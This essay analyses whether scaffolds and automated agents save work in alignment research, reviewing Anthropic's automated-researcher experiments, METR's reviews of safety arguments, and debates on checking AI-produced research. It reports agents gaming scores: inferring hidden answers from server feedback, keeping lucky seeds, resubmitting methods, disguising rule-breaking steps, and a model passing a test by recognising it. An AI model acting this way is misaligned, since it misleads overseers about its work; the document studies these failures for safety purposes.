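It is hard to judge what a model can do from its results with a hand-built scaffold, because a person who divides a job into steps the model can manage has already done part of the job, perhaps the part where the model would have failed. On this view, knowing how to break up an unfamiliar job and what tools to make for it is a large part of general ability, and a hand-built scaffold supplies that knowledge for only one kind of task. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* asked whether language models might be unable to reason generally at all, and later gained a note that newer results suggested they could.

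If that view is right, a model that can build its own scaffolds has gained the missing ability, and hand-built scaffolds should lose most of their value. The solvers that GPT-6 Astra wrote during puzzle games fit this view well, as does Karten's account of an AI that played several Pokémon games. A person edited its scaffold in the early games, but by Pokémon Crystal the model was naming its own strategies and turning them into reusable tools.

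Others would object that the same argument would apply to capable people, who also use tools. An accountant doesn't lack general ability just because someone else invented the spreadsheet. This reply is fair for general tools such as a searchable log, but weaker for a scaffold that prescribes every step of one job.

A model's ability to build scaffolds also seems partly separate from its ability to do the tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini built scaffolds for itself, its average score rose from 48.8% to 70.6% in one coding environment and to 65.6% in another. It could therefore write a program for questions it often got wrong when asked directly. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes writing useful changes to a scaffold from benefiting from them. According to *Harness Self-Evolution*, an online guide, the paper found that the two abilities don't reliably go together and that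 neither reliably matches a model's skill at the tasks.

The studies disagree about how much the builder matters. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* reports that in the paper on updating, scores differed by at most 3.1 points when models of different strength wrote the changes. In Qian and colleagues' study, the average scores for the best and worst builders were 31 points apart, probably because those builders could replace the weaker model with a program, so their own skill counted directly. A better prompt or note, by contrast, helps only if the model that reads it can use it.

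Karten has argued that long games are "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem", but according to the later work on ARC-AGI-3, Continual Harness works best with strong models. A scaffold that the model writes for itself can't be much better than the model's understanding of the game. If the model misunderstands a rule, it will save the mistake as a skill and repeat it.

### What people still supply

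A builder needs some way to tell whether a change helped. When Wang and colleagues took away the tests that graded each attempt, rewriting the scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. *HarnessPro* (2026) has a model write its own tests and reports better results at lower cost on three benchmarks. This could remove the need for graded answers during the build, but the researchers still needed the benchmarks' answers to check that it worked. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to revise scaffolds, which also relies on graded feedback on new tasks.

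People also have to prevent the agent from tampering with its score. Lin and colleagues made the grading program and the model's settings read-only, because an agent that could edit them might raise its score by disabling the grader or giving itself more time to reason. People also have to decide what the score should measure. According to NeuronFeed's *lilian weng maps harness engineering as path to ai self improvement*, Lilian Weng, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, expects models to absorb many improvements now built into scaffolds, but writes that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear".

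*Self-Harness* (2026) includes a check on unseen tasks in its loop, keeping an edit only if it improves results without making performance on those tasks unacceptably worse. This is a good safeguard, but the scaffold gradually becomes tuned to the tasks used to choose edits. A final test needs tasks that played no part in the build, like the 34 that Wang and colleagues used.

The example tasks may now be the largest human cost. If somebody has to answer Qian and colleagues' 195 examples by hand before a builder can use them, that costs 195 times *h*. Each later task saves less than *h*, so the break-even count is above 195 even if the computing is free. A company that has kept records of finished work already has its examples, so its break-even count could be very low. For a new kind of work, somebody first has to do a good deal of it by hand and be able to tell which results were right.

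## Anthropic's automated researchers on alignment problems with a score

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is new work of this kind. It has few finished examples to learn from, and people often disagree about whether a result is right. The field includes training chatbots not to lie and working out how people could supervise an AI much smarter than they are. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which agents did some of this research, on problems chosen because a program could grade the results.

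### A weak teacher and a strong student

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, they couldn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a stand-in for each side. A small, weak model takes the place of the human raters, and a larger, stronger model takes the place of the superhuman AI. The experiment has three steps:

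1. Train the small model on correct answers. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. This model is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, roughly the best that the student could do.

The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered". In plainer terms than those of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the formula is:

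performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, so it scores 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

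A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has relevant abilities from its earlier training. The labels show it what the task is, and it can then use those abilities even where some labels are wrong. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

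Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. A superhuman model will have learned a lot about how people behave, so it may copy human mistakes more readily than a student model copies a small model's. Today's models were also trained on text by people who do these tasks well, so their knowledge may be easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be.

### Nine agents in five days

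In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of predicting which replies people prefer. They used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best one scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. In the invented example, a student scoring 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and one scoring 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time.

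Each agent had its own workspace, code for the published methods, some helper functions for training models, and a server that scored its predictions. It could also share findings and code with the other agents. The agents decided for themselves what to try and when. A 2025 forum post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguished automating a process that people designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. The post expressed much more doubt that the models of the time could do the second. The 2026 agents did this kind of research on one problem.

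Many of the agents' ideas were simple. In one method, which scored 0.68, the student trained first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. Another method, which scored 0.75, kept the half of the examples where the teacher's labels best matched the student's own measure of which texts were similar. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them.

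The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid outside researchers in its later study, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800, about the same as the agents' work. The agents' score was four times as high.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked to the server that produced the final score, so some of their 0.97 is probably luck or tuning to that test.

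Results on other tasks are better evidence that a method works. Wen and colleagues applied the best method to judging answers to maths problems and judging computer programs, changing its settings but not its steps. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programs, still double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on programs worse.

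### Which human input helped

The agents worked without detailed instructions, but they still depended on a good deal of expertise. Some of what people tried to give them also got in the way:

| Input | Apparent effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with hidden answers | Showed within hours whether an idea worked | Every agent had them, so nobody measured the effect |
| Code for published methods | Gave the agents something to build on | The same |
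| A different vague direction for each agent | Faster progress and a higher final score | One team of nine with directions and one without |
| A fixed workflow | Lower scores | Development logs |
| A long list of specific ideas, written in advance | Much lower scores | Development logs |

The directions were deliberately vague. One agent was told to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another to change how much weight each example carried in training. Without directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and their best score was a little under three times the researchers' 0.23. An expert could write nine such directions in an hour without knowing which would work.

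The fixed workflow told the agents to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training and analyse the results. This made the agents commit too early. Suppose an idea works only if the student can already spot most of the teacher's mistakes. An agent free to choose its steps can check this on a few hundred examples before training anything. An agent in the workflow goes from the plan to full training, which could take up to two hours, and only then finds out that the assumption was false.

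The list of ideas failed for a similar reason. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents that had to follow the list kept using computing time on them after the early results were bad. The list also had too many variations on a few approaches. But Claude wrote it, and a good researcher's list might do better. The workflow's failure also doesn't show that all prescriptive scaffolds would fail. In the data-selection study by Kang and colleagues, the strict rules that helped the agents came with published methods, whereas this workflow supplied only an order of steps.

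Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic search that kept and varied ideas according to their scores. A score alone doesn't show why an idea failed, so the search might abandon an idea that an agent could get to work by reading the training log and lowering a setting that was too high. They also found that agents did better with a full copy of everyone's findings in their own files than with a search tool, because the tool returns only what an agent thinks to ask for.

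These findings are plausible and fit how people do research, but the evidence for them is thin. All except the result on vague directions come from development logs. Wen and colleagues say the findings were consistent across many runs but not validated at full scale, and they give no scores for the fixed workflow. The test of vague directions compared only two teams, so luck could account for part of the difference between them.

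The $18,000 also excludes the work of making the tests. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into making them hard to exploit. For example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the answer from the difficulty. They don't say how long this took. If two people each spent a month on it at $150 an hour, it would have cost about $50,000, nearly three times as much as the agents.

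### Scores that agents exploited

Even so, the agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem that none of the researchers had predicted. Some agents found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, so they didn't need the teacher. Some repeated a training run with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out a few hidden answers from changes in the server's score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

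Patching the tests only led the agents to new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten or fewer over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit than maths or programming. They recommend testing any method the agents find on data not used in the search, as they did.

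The findings also failed to carry over when Wen and colleagues adapted one method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's own training system. The method raised the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. It depends on how strongly the untrained student favors one reply over the other, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to be much use. Wen and colleagues had tried only one simple way of measuring them, and they suspect that a better one might help.

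Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. But the technical report describes it as one of the top ideas, and it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the best method, but it supports Wen and colleagues' more general warning that agents tend to find tricks suited to the particular data and models they work with.

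### One scaffold for ten failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had agents correct specific kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. It used the same scaffold for ten of these behaviours.

In each run, four agents first survey the published research and write a short guide to each relevant method. Five research agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper. A monitoring model checks the code against the rules, which forbid using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes on a forum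 that all five agents can read.

This procedure is more fixed than the one Wen and colleagues recommended, but it still worked, probably because its steps mostly keep the agents honest and leave the choice of method to them. An agent also loses little time by testing a bad idea in full, since each attempt takes only 30 minutes of training.

For each failure, the agents worked on three to five published tests, or benchmarks. The score for each one is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the new training closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that does nothing on one benchmark gets zero overall, however well it does on the others. These are the best results from the main runs:

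| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
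| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The average is 59%. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did well in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and a model then grades the conversation. These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than the April study provided.

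Anthropic says that the agents improved the benchmark scores without degrading the models' capabilities, but all ten methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its loss was too large to be chance. Because the test had so few questions, that meant a drop of about 11 to 13 points, so a method could pass with a 10-point loss, which might well be enough for a company to refuse to release the model.

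### How fair was the contest with people?

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. All had worked in the field for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

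That comparison is very uneven, because each researcher submitted a written proposal without running it, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. The scoring also heavily penalized untested ideas, since a mistake that ruined the result on one benchmark, or caused a large loss of capability, reduced the score to zero. The study's chart gives scores of 51% and 68% for two of the deception ideas. If the other four scored zero, the average is 20%, so that figure may mostly reflect how often an untested idea fails completely.

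The gap between the best results is much smaller. Anthropic puts the agents' best method on deception 20% above the best human idea, which fits the 82% and 68% in the chart. Both methods trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly. A researcher with a GPU and a few days to correct mistakes might have closed much of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, and suggest agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

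The cost comparison still favours the agents. On the four failures where at least one human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, a team of five agents took an average of 8.6 hours, or 43 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea. That costs $172 at the study's figure of $4 an hour for model use, or about $950 at the April rate of $22, which includes training. A researcher who used the full eight hours on one idea, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

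Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and found no measurable difference in scores. On jailbreaks, they gave each agent in a team a different human idea. The team explored more widely at first, but the agents settled on the same approach within about 20 methods, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

This seems to contradict the April result that different starting points helped a lot. The August comparison had seven teams of each kind and the April one had a single team, so the August result is more reliable for its own task. The tasks also differed, and in August every agent could read a survey of published methods, which already contained much of what an experienced researcher would suggest. Teams working on sycophancy without internet access closed 29% of the gap when they had the survey and 21% when they didn't,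 though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and don't consider the difference established. Human knowledge may have mattered as much in August as in April, but reached the agents through published papers.

### Training a stronger model in 60 hours

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what an AI company would need, having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures together. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

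This is an impressive result for so little data, but 65% is probably too high because the agent improved the model against Petri audits and the reported score comes from the same kind of audit. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure also has to deal with problems outside the ten failures. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't apply directly to alignment as a whole. They also haven't tested whether the gains would last through the long further training that commercial models get.

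Chen and colleagues checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a step that broke the rules. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that got a lucky score, ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none was the method they reported.

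The 2.4% is a minimum, because it counts only what the monitoring model caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, since such plans usually appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but they might not in a later model's. The tests were also harder to exploit than in April, which probably helped keep the rate low. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they couldn't read the scoring program's questions.

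### How reuse spreads the build cost

The search loop, the monitor, the forum and the scoring program were the same for all ten failures. Each new failure needed its own definition, a set of benchmarks, a hidden benchmark, and instructions for the Petri audit. Researchers elsewhere had already published most of the benchmarks, which saved a lot of work, but Chen and colleagues still had to check them. They read about 25 questions and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark to make sure the answers were right and the benchmark produced the behaviour in question.

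With five benchmarks for a failure, the team has 250 items to read. At two minutes each, the reading takes just over eight hours and costs about $1,250 at $150 an hour, even if the team rejects nothing. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, plus the GPUs. By this estimate, even a light check of existing tests costs more than the agents' model use.

As an invented example, suppose the shared scaffold takes 1,000 hours to build, and a researcher would need 200 hours to find an equally good fix for each failure by hand. With the scaffold, each failure takes 10 hours of running the agents and reading their results. The researcher would need tests too, so the scaffold adds only the work of making those tests safe from exploitation. If that takes 40 hours per failure, the scaffold saves 150 hours per failure and breaks even after seven failures. If it takes 140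 hours, the scaffold saves 50 hours per failure and breaks even after 20.

Reuse therefore reduces the shared work per failure but not the work of preparing each new set of tests. Tests also become unusable as models improve. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90%, which left room for improvement, and better models will exceed that limit on more benchmarks. Anthropic has released the scaffold for others to use, which could spread the 1,000 hours over many more problems, but other groups would still need tests for the failures they care about.

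### Does the bottleneck move to evaluation?

Wen and colleagues claim that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting them or fitting their methods too closely to one test. If agents can test 150 methods in two days, the supply of ideas is no longer the obvious limit, and a flaw in the evaluation does more damage because the agents search much harder for high scores.

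The August study supports this better than the April one. In one trial, Chen and colleagues gave a team a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of the usual three. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on a related one that the team hadn't used. On two others it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. Chen and colleagues repeated the trial on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each with a different benchmark. All three improved results on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the others was close to zero. The agents were equally capable in every case, so the choice of tests determined whether their work was useful.

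More searching also stopped helping at some point. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did as well in the Petri audit as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. Better tests might have revealed differences between the good methods. Chen and colleagues also offer other explanations, including that models this small can't become much safer in 30 minutes of training. With four methods for each of two failures, they can't tell which explanation is right.

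Longer experiments could make computing the bottleneck instead. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make it impossible to test 150 methods in a weekend. When Chen and colleagues moved up to models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, each run used 96 GPUs for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. They had added a check in advance for models that refuse too many harmless requests, because they knew a model can look safer by refusing more. The highest-scoring version of each model failed that check. Such foresight is a large part of designing an evaluation, and its cost is hard to estimate.

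Agents might also take over some of the evaluation work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving methods for evaluating AI. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. If this works, preparing tests for each failure would also take less work, and the scaffold would break even much sooner.

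In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely measure what matters most, whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance. Every test is a substitute for that measurement, and somebody has to judge how good a substitute it is. If agents also design the measures, Bowkis and colleagues expect the flaws to be harder for people to spot, and a flaw in one measure would affect all the later research that tries to improve scores on it.

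Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it might help with this problem. A method that reliably drew good judgments from a strong model with only weak supervision could train agents to assess work that people can't easily grade. The production trial doesn't yet suggest such a method is close. It is reasonable to call evaluation design the bottleneck for failures that people can already recognise, since more effort can produce better tests. For research that no score captures, people would first have to agree on what to measure.

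## Alignment research whose quality no score captures

The agents in Anthropic's experiments worked towards scores that people had chosen. But somebody also has to decide whether a new model is safe to deploy, and no score settles that. Anthropic publishes arguments about how dangerous its models are, and outside reviewers have assessed some of these arguments. Judging whether such an argument is sound is a good task to try to encode, because experts have already done it and described how.

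### One safety argument and its reviewers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the danger that a model could automate research, which might speed up work on weapons or more powerful AI. It argued that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model, because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company and AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

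For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewers divided the argument into claims and considered whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for each claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported it, and whether they agreed with it. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and the reviewers also saw unpublished evidence, including the survey questions. They found four significant issues and three minor ones, and five of the seven were about the survey.

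METR's reviewers agreed with the conclusion anyway. In a summary of the original version of the review, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. The reviewers relied on METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field.

### Turning the review into rules

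METR's three questions would make good instructions for an agent, and anyone could copy them in minutes. The agent would also need rules for answering them. Here are four possible rules, with what their author would have to know first:

| Draft rule | What the author has to settle first |
|---|---|
| A survey must be able to detect a risk of the size that matters | How small a risk is acceptable |
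| The argument must rule out every dangerous ability | Which abilities are dangerous |
| Evidence about AI research also counts for other fields | Whether AI research really becomes automated first |
| An issue is critical if it would change the conclusion | Whether the conclusion is right |

The survey rule is the easiest to write. On the most important question, the lowest answer Anthropic's employees could choose was a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people give any percentage, and a rule requiring this would be useful in any later review. Somebody who knew only that surveys should be large would have written a worse rule, because METR counted the small sample as a minor issue and a thousand employees choosing from the same answers would have left the same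 doubt.

The rule about dangerous abilities is much harder. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research. METR objected that AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. An agent told to check for full automation would have missed this possibility. A better rule requires somebody to work out how much partial automation speeds up research, which experts still can't do with confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

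The last rule in the table comes from METR, whose reviewers call an issue critical if it is severe enough to make them significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Experts can apply this rule because they can form an opinion about the conclusion, but an agent that can't form one can't apply it. A mechanical rule wouldn't help. If four significant issues were enough to reject an argument, the agent would have rejected a conclusion that METR believed was true.

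Worked examples have similar problems. METR accepted the February conclusion partly because the model had been in public use for months. An agent that copied this verdict might learn to tolerate weak evidence, which would be a mistake when judging a model before its release. In a later case, the answer itself was in dispute. In its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders using METR's October assessment as an example would also lack most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

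### The argument and its premises

This attempt suggests a general argument about research of this kind:

1. A scaffold can carry only expertise that somebody can state or test.
2. People often can't yet state or test the judgement that alignment research needs.
3. Learning to state or test it would take much of the research itself.
4. So encoding the judgement costs about as much as doing the research.

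If the premises hold, building a scaffold for a single project takes about as much work as doing the project by hand, so the scaffold can't save work. R1's experts couldn't state everything they knew either, but they could see a bad layout on a diagram and explain what was wrong, whereas a bad safety argument may look sound until the model does harm.

### Judgement that nobody wrote down

Unlike R1, which had only its rules, a language model also learns from text that nobody has turned into rules. Nobody had to write a guide to good philosophy, for example, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith judged that the leading models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

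Models may be learning research judgement in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If matching means making the same choice, Claude's choices are becoming more like those of Anthropic's researchers, which is useful only as far as the researchers' judgement is good.

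The same training could work less well for alignment. Carlsmith points out that the field is young, with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback. A company could try to train a model to imitate one outstanding researcher, but that person may not have written enough.

Learned judgement is a good reason to think that an agent can know more than its scaffold contains, but it doesn't make a domain scaffold a better investment. A minimal scaffold may be enough for a model that already has the judgement. If the model lacks it and nobody can state what is missing, a more elaborate scaffold can't supply it. The company therefore needs to find out whether its model has the judgement, which requires somebody who can judge the model's research.

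### What experiments and proofs can settle

How hard this is depends on the research. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | An example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measurement improved | Making a chatbot flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out which training data makes a model misbehave |
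| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Deciding which dangers a safety argument has to cover |

In both of Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, the goal was to raise a numerical score, but most of what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research is closer to normal science. An experiment may need interpretation, but people can test the interpretation with another experiment, and experiments on models run much faster than experiments in biology. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating this work.

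Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because neither experiments nor formal methods can settle it by the time somebody needs the answer. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could test its predictions. Philosophy and forecasts about the distant future are conceptual, and people have a poor record of agreeing on them. A safety argument is at least partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

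Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve how people evaluate the rest. Agents could run many experiments on methods of supervision. In one, a model with no access to recent results in string theory would help physicists from other specialities reach those results. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods helped people find them. If this works, making judgement testable may still take a lot of research, but agents would do much of it, so the build cost would be mostly computing and could be far below what experts would charge.

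Mathematics needs much less of this work because people already have reliable ways to check it. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science for that reason, even when people do the checking. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The checker needs no advice about how to find a proof, so someone can give a model an open problem in a single prompt and use the checker to reject failed proofs.

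OpenAI made progress on about 9% of the problems. At that success rate, most scaffolds wouldn't be worth building, because a person would have to check all the failures. But if a problem would take a mathematician 500 hours, a 9% chance of solving it saves 45 hours on average, far more than it takes to send a prompt and run a proof checker. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, which shows that mathematical writing can look right when it isn't.

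Alignment researchers can use proofs too, and some have tried to define agency or hidden backdoors mathematically. A computer could check a proof that a model is "safe", but someone would still have to judge whether the definition of "safe" covers the harms people care about.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Experts may be able to recognise good research without being able to describe it in advance. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, relied on this in a 2022 proposal for a "minimal viable product" for alignment. People would build a system just good enough to do alignment research, check its work, and use the results to align stronger systems, instead of working out how to align superhuman AI by themselves. This would save labour if checking the research took much less effort than producing it.

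Carlsmith defines such a system as one that can safely do every kind of thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If people could have solved the problem without AI, they must be able to recognise a solution, but they would have been checking the work of colleagues, whom they can usually trust to be trying to get it right. Carlsmith compares checking an AI's work to a detective hearing an alibi. A detailed, consistent story helps the suspect only if the suspect would have struggled to invent it. Similarly, a convincing paper is weaker evidence for its finding if the AI could have written an equally convincing one had the finding been false.

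John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that people can outsource alignment research without having the expertise themselves. They would have to specify the problem and notice when the answer solves a different, easier one. If they could do both reliably, they would already have much of the understanding they hoped to get by outsourcing. People face the same difficulty when they hire in an unfamiliar field, and replacing the employee with an AI doesn't remove it.

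Wentworth's argument is too strong as a general rule about outsourcing. Patients benefit from surgeons without knowing how to operate, because hospitals can count how many patients survive. Nobody has a comparable record for the alignment of superhuman AI, so the argument is much more convincing there. Even if delegation requires an expert, it can still save that expert time. If the work would take 100 hours to produce and takes 10 to check, the expert saves 90. But the argument is a reason to doubt that AI will make up for a shortage of experts.

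Checking can also take a long time. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of a report whose main evidence was a 16-person survey. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for replies, but the review gives no evidence that experts can quickly recognise a sound safety argument.

### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* gives several reasons why AI research may be harder to check than human research. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where the standard is less clear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. They are concerned about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called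 the aether until experiments and a better theory showed otherwise. But a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct the mistake.

The argument holds even if the AI never sabotages research on purpose. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 90 ordinary errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the ordinary errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82 in total. If training then removes all but five of the ordinary errors and leaves the subtle ones, reviewers will catch only about 37% of the remaining errors. The training has helped, because roughly 9 or 10 errors get through instead of 18. But a reviewer who still expects to catch 82% of errors will trust the work too much, and if the agent produces ten times as many papers, far more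 errors will get through than before.

Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file scheming_test.py. The model under test might behave well only because the file name reveals the test. After finding this mistake, a reviewer could easily add a rule about file names, but the next mistake would probably be different.

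People can combine papers badly even if each paper is right about its own results. Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming, and each would miss a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that such a model passes all ten is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and every study misses the problem if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the model's chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher.

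An agent that graded the studies one by one would find nothing wrong. A rule against shared assumptions would help only with assumptions that somebody had noticed. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, since the copies have the same training. Using only the few most important papers would simplify the dependencies, but the conclusion would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose them.

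Critics of the paper reply that people would learn to give AI-generated research less weight. If each of a thousand AI papers counted for a hundredth as much as a human paper, together they would count for about as much as ten human papers. On this view, the main result is wasted effort rather than false confidence. That seems right for reviewers who know how unreliable the papers are, but the correct discount is hard to estimate. Engineers who test safety-critical machines also rightly point out that many failures become routine to check for once somebody has found them. The hardest remaining cases would be models that behave differently because they are being tested.

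### Reusing the rules

The time spent writing grading rules can be recovered over several projects. METR's criticisms of the survey could apply to any AI company, so an agent could check for the same faults in every future report. Suppose a review takes 200 hours, including 60 hours of routine checks of wording, numbers and survey methods. If the rules for these checks take 120 hours to write and test, and save 40 hours per review after subtracting time for checking and upkeep, they break even after three reviews.

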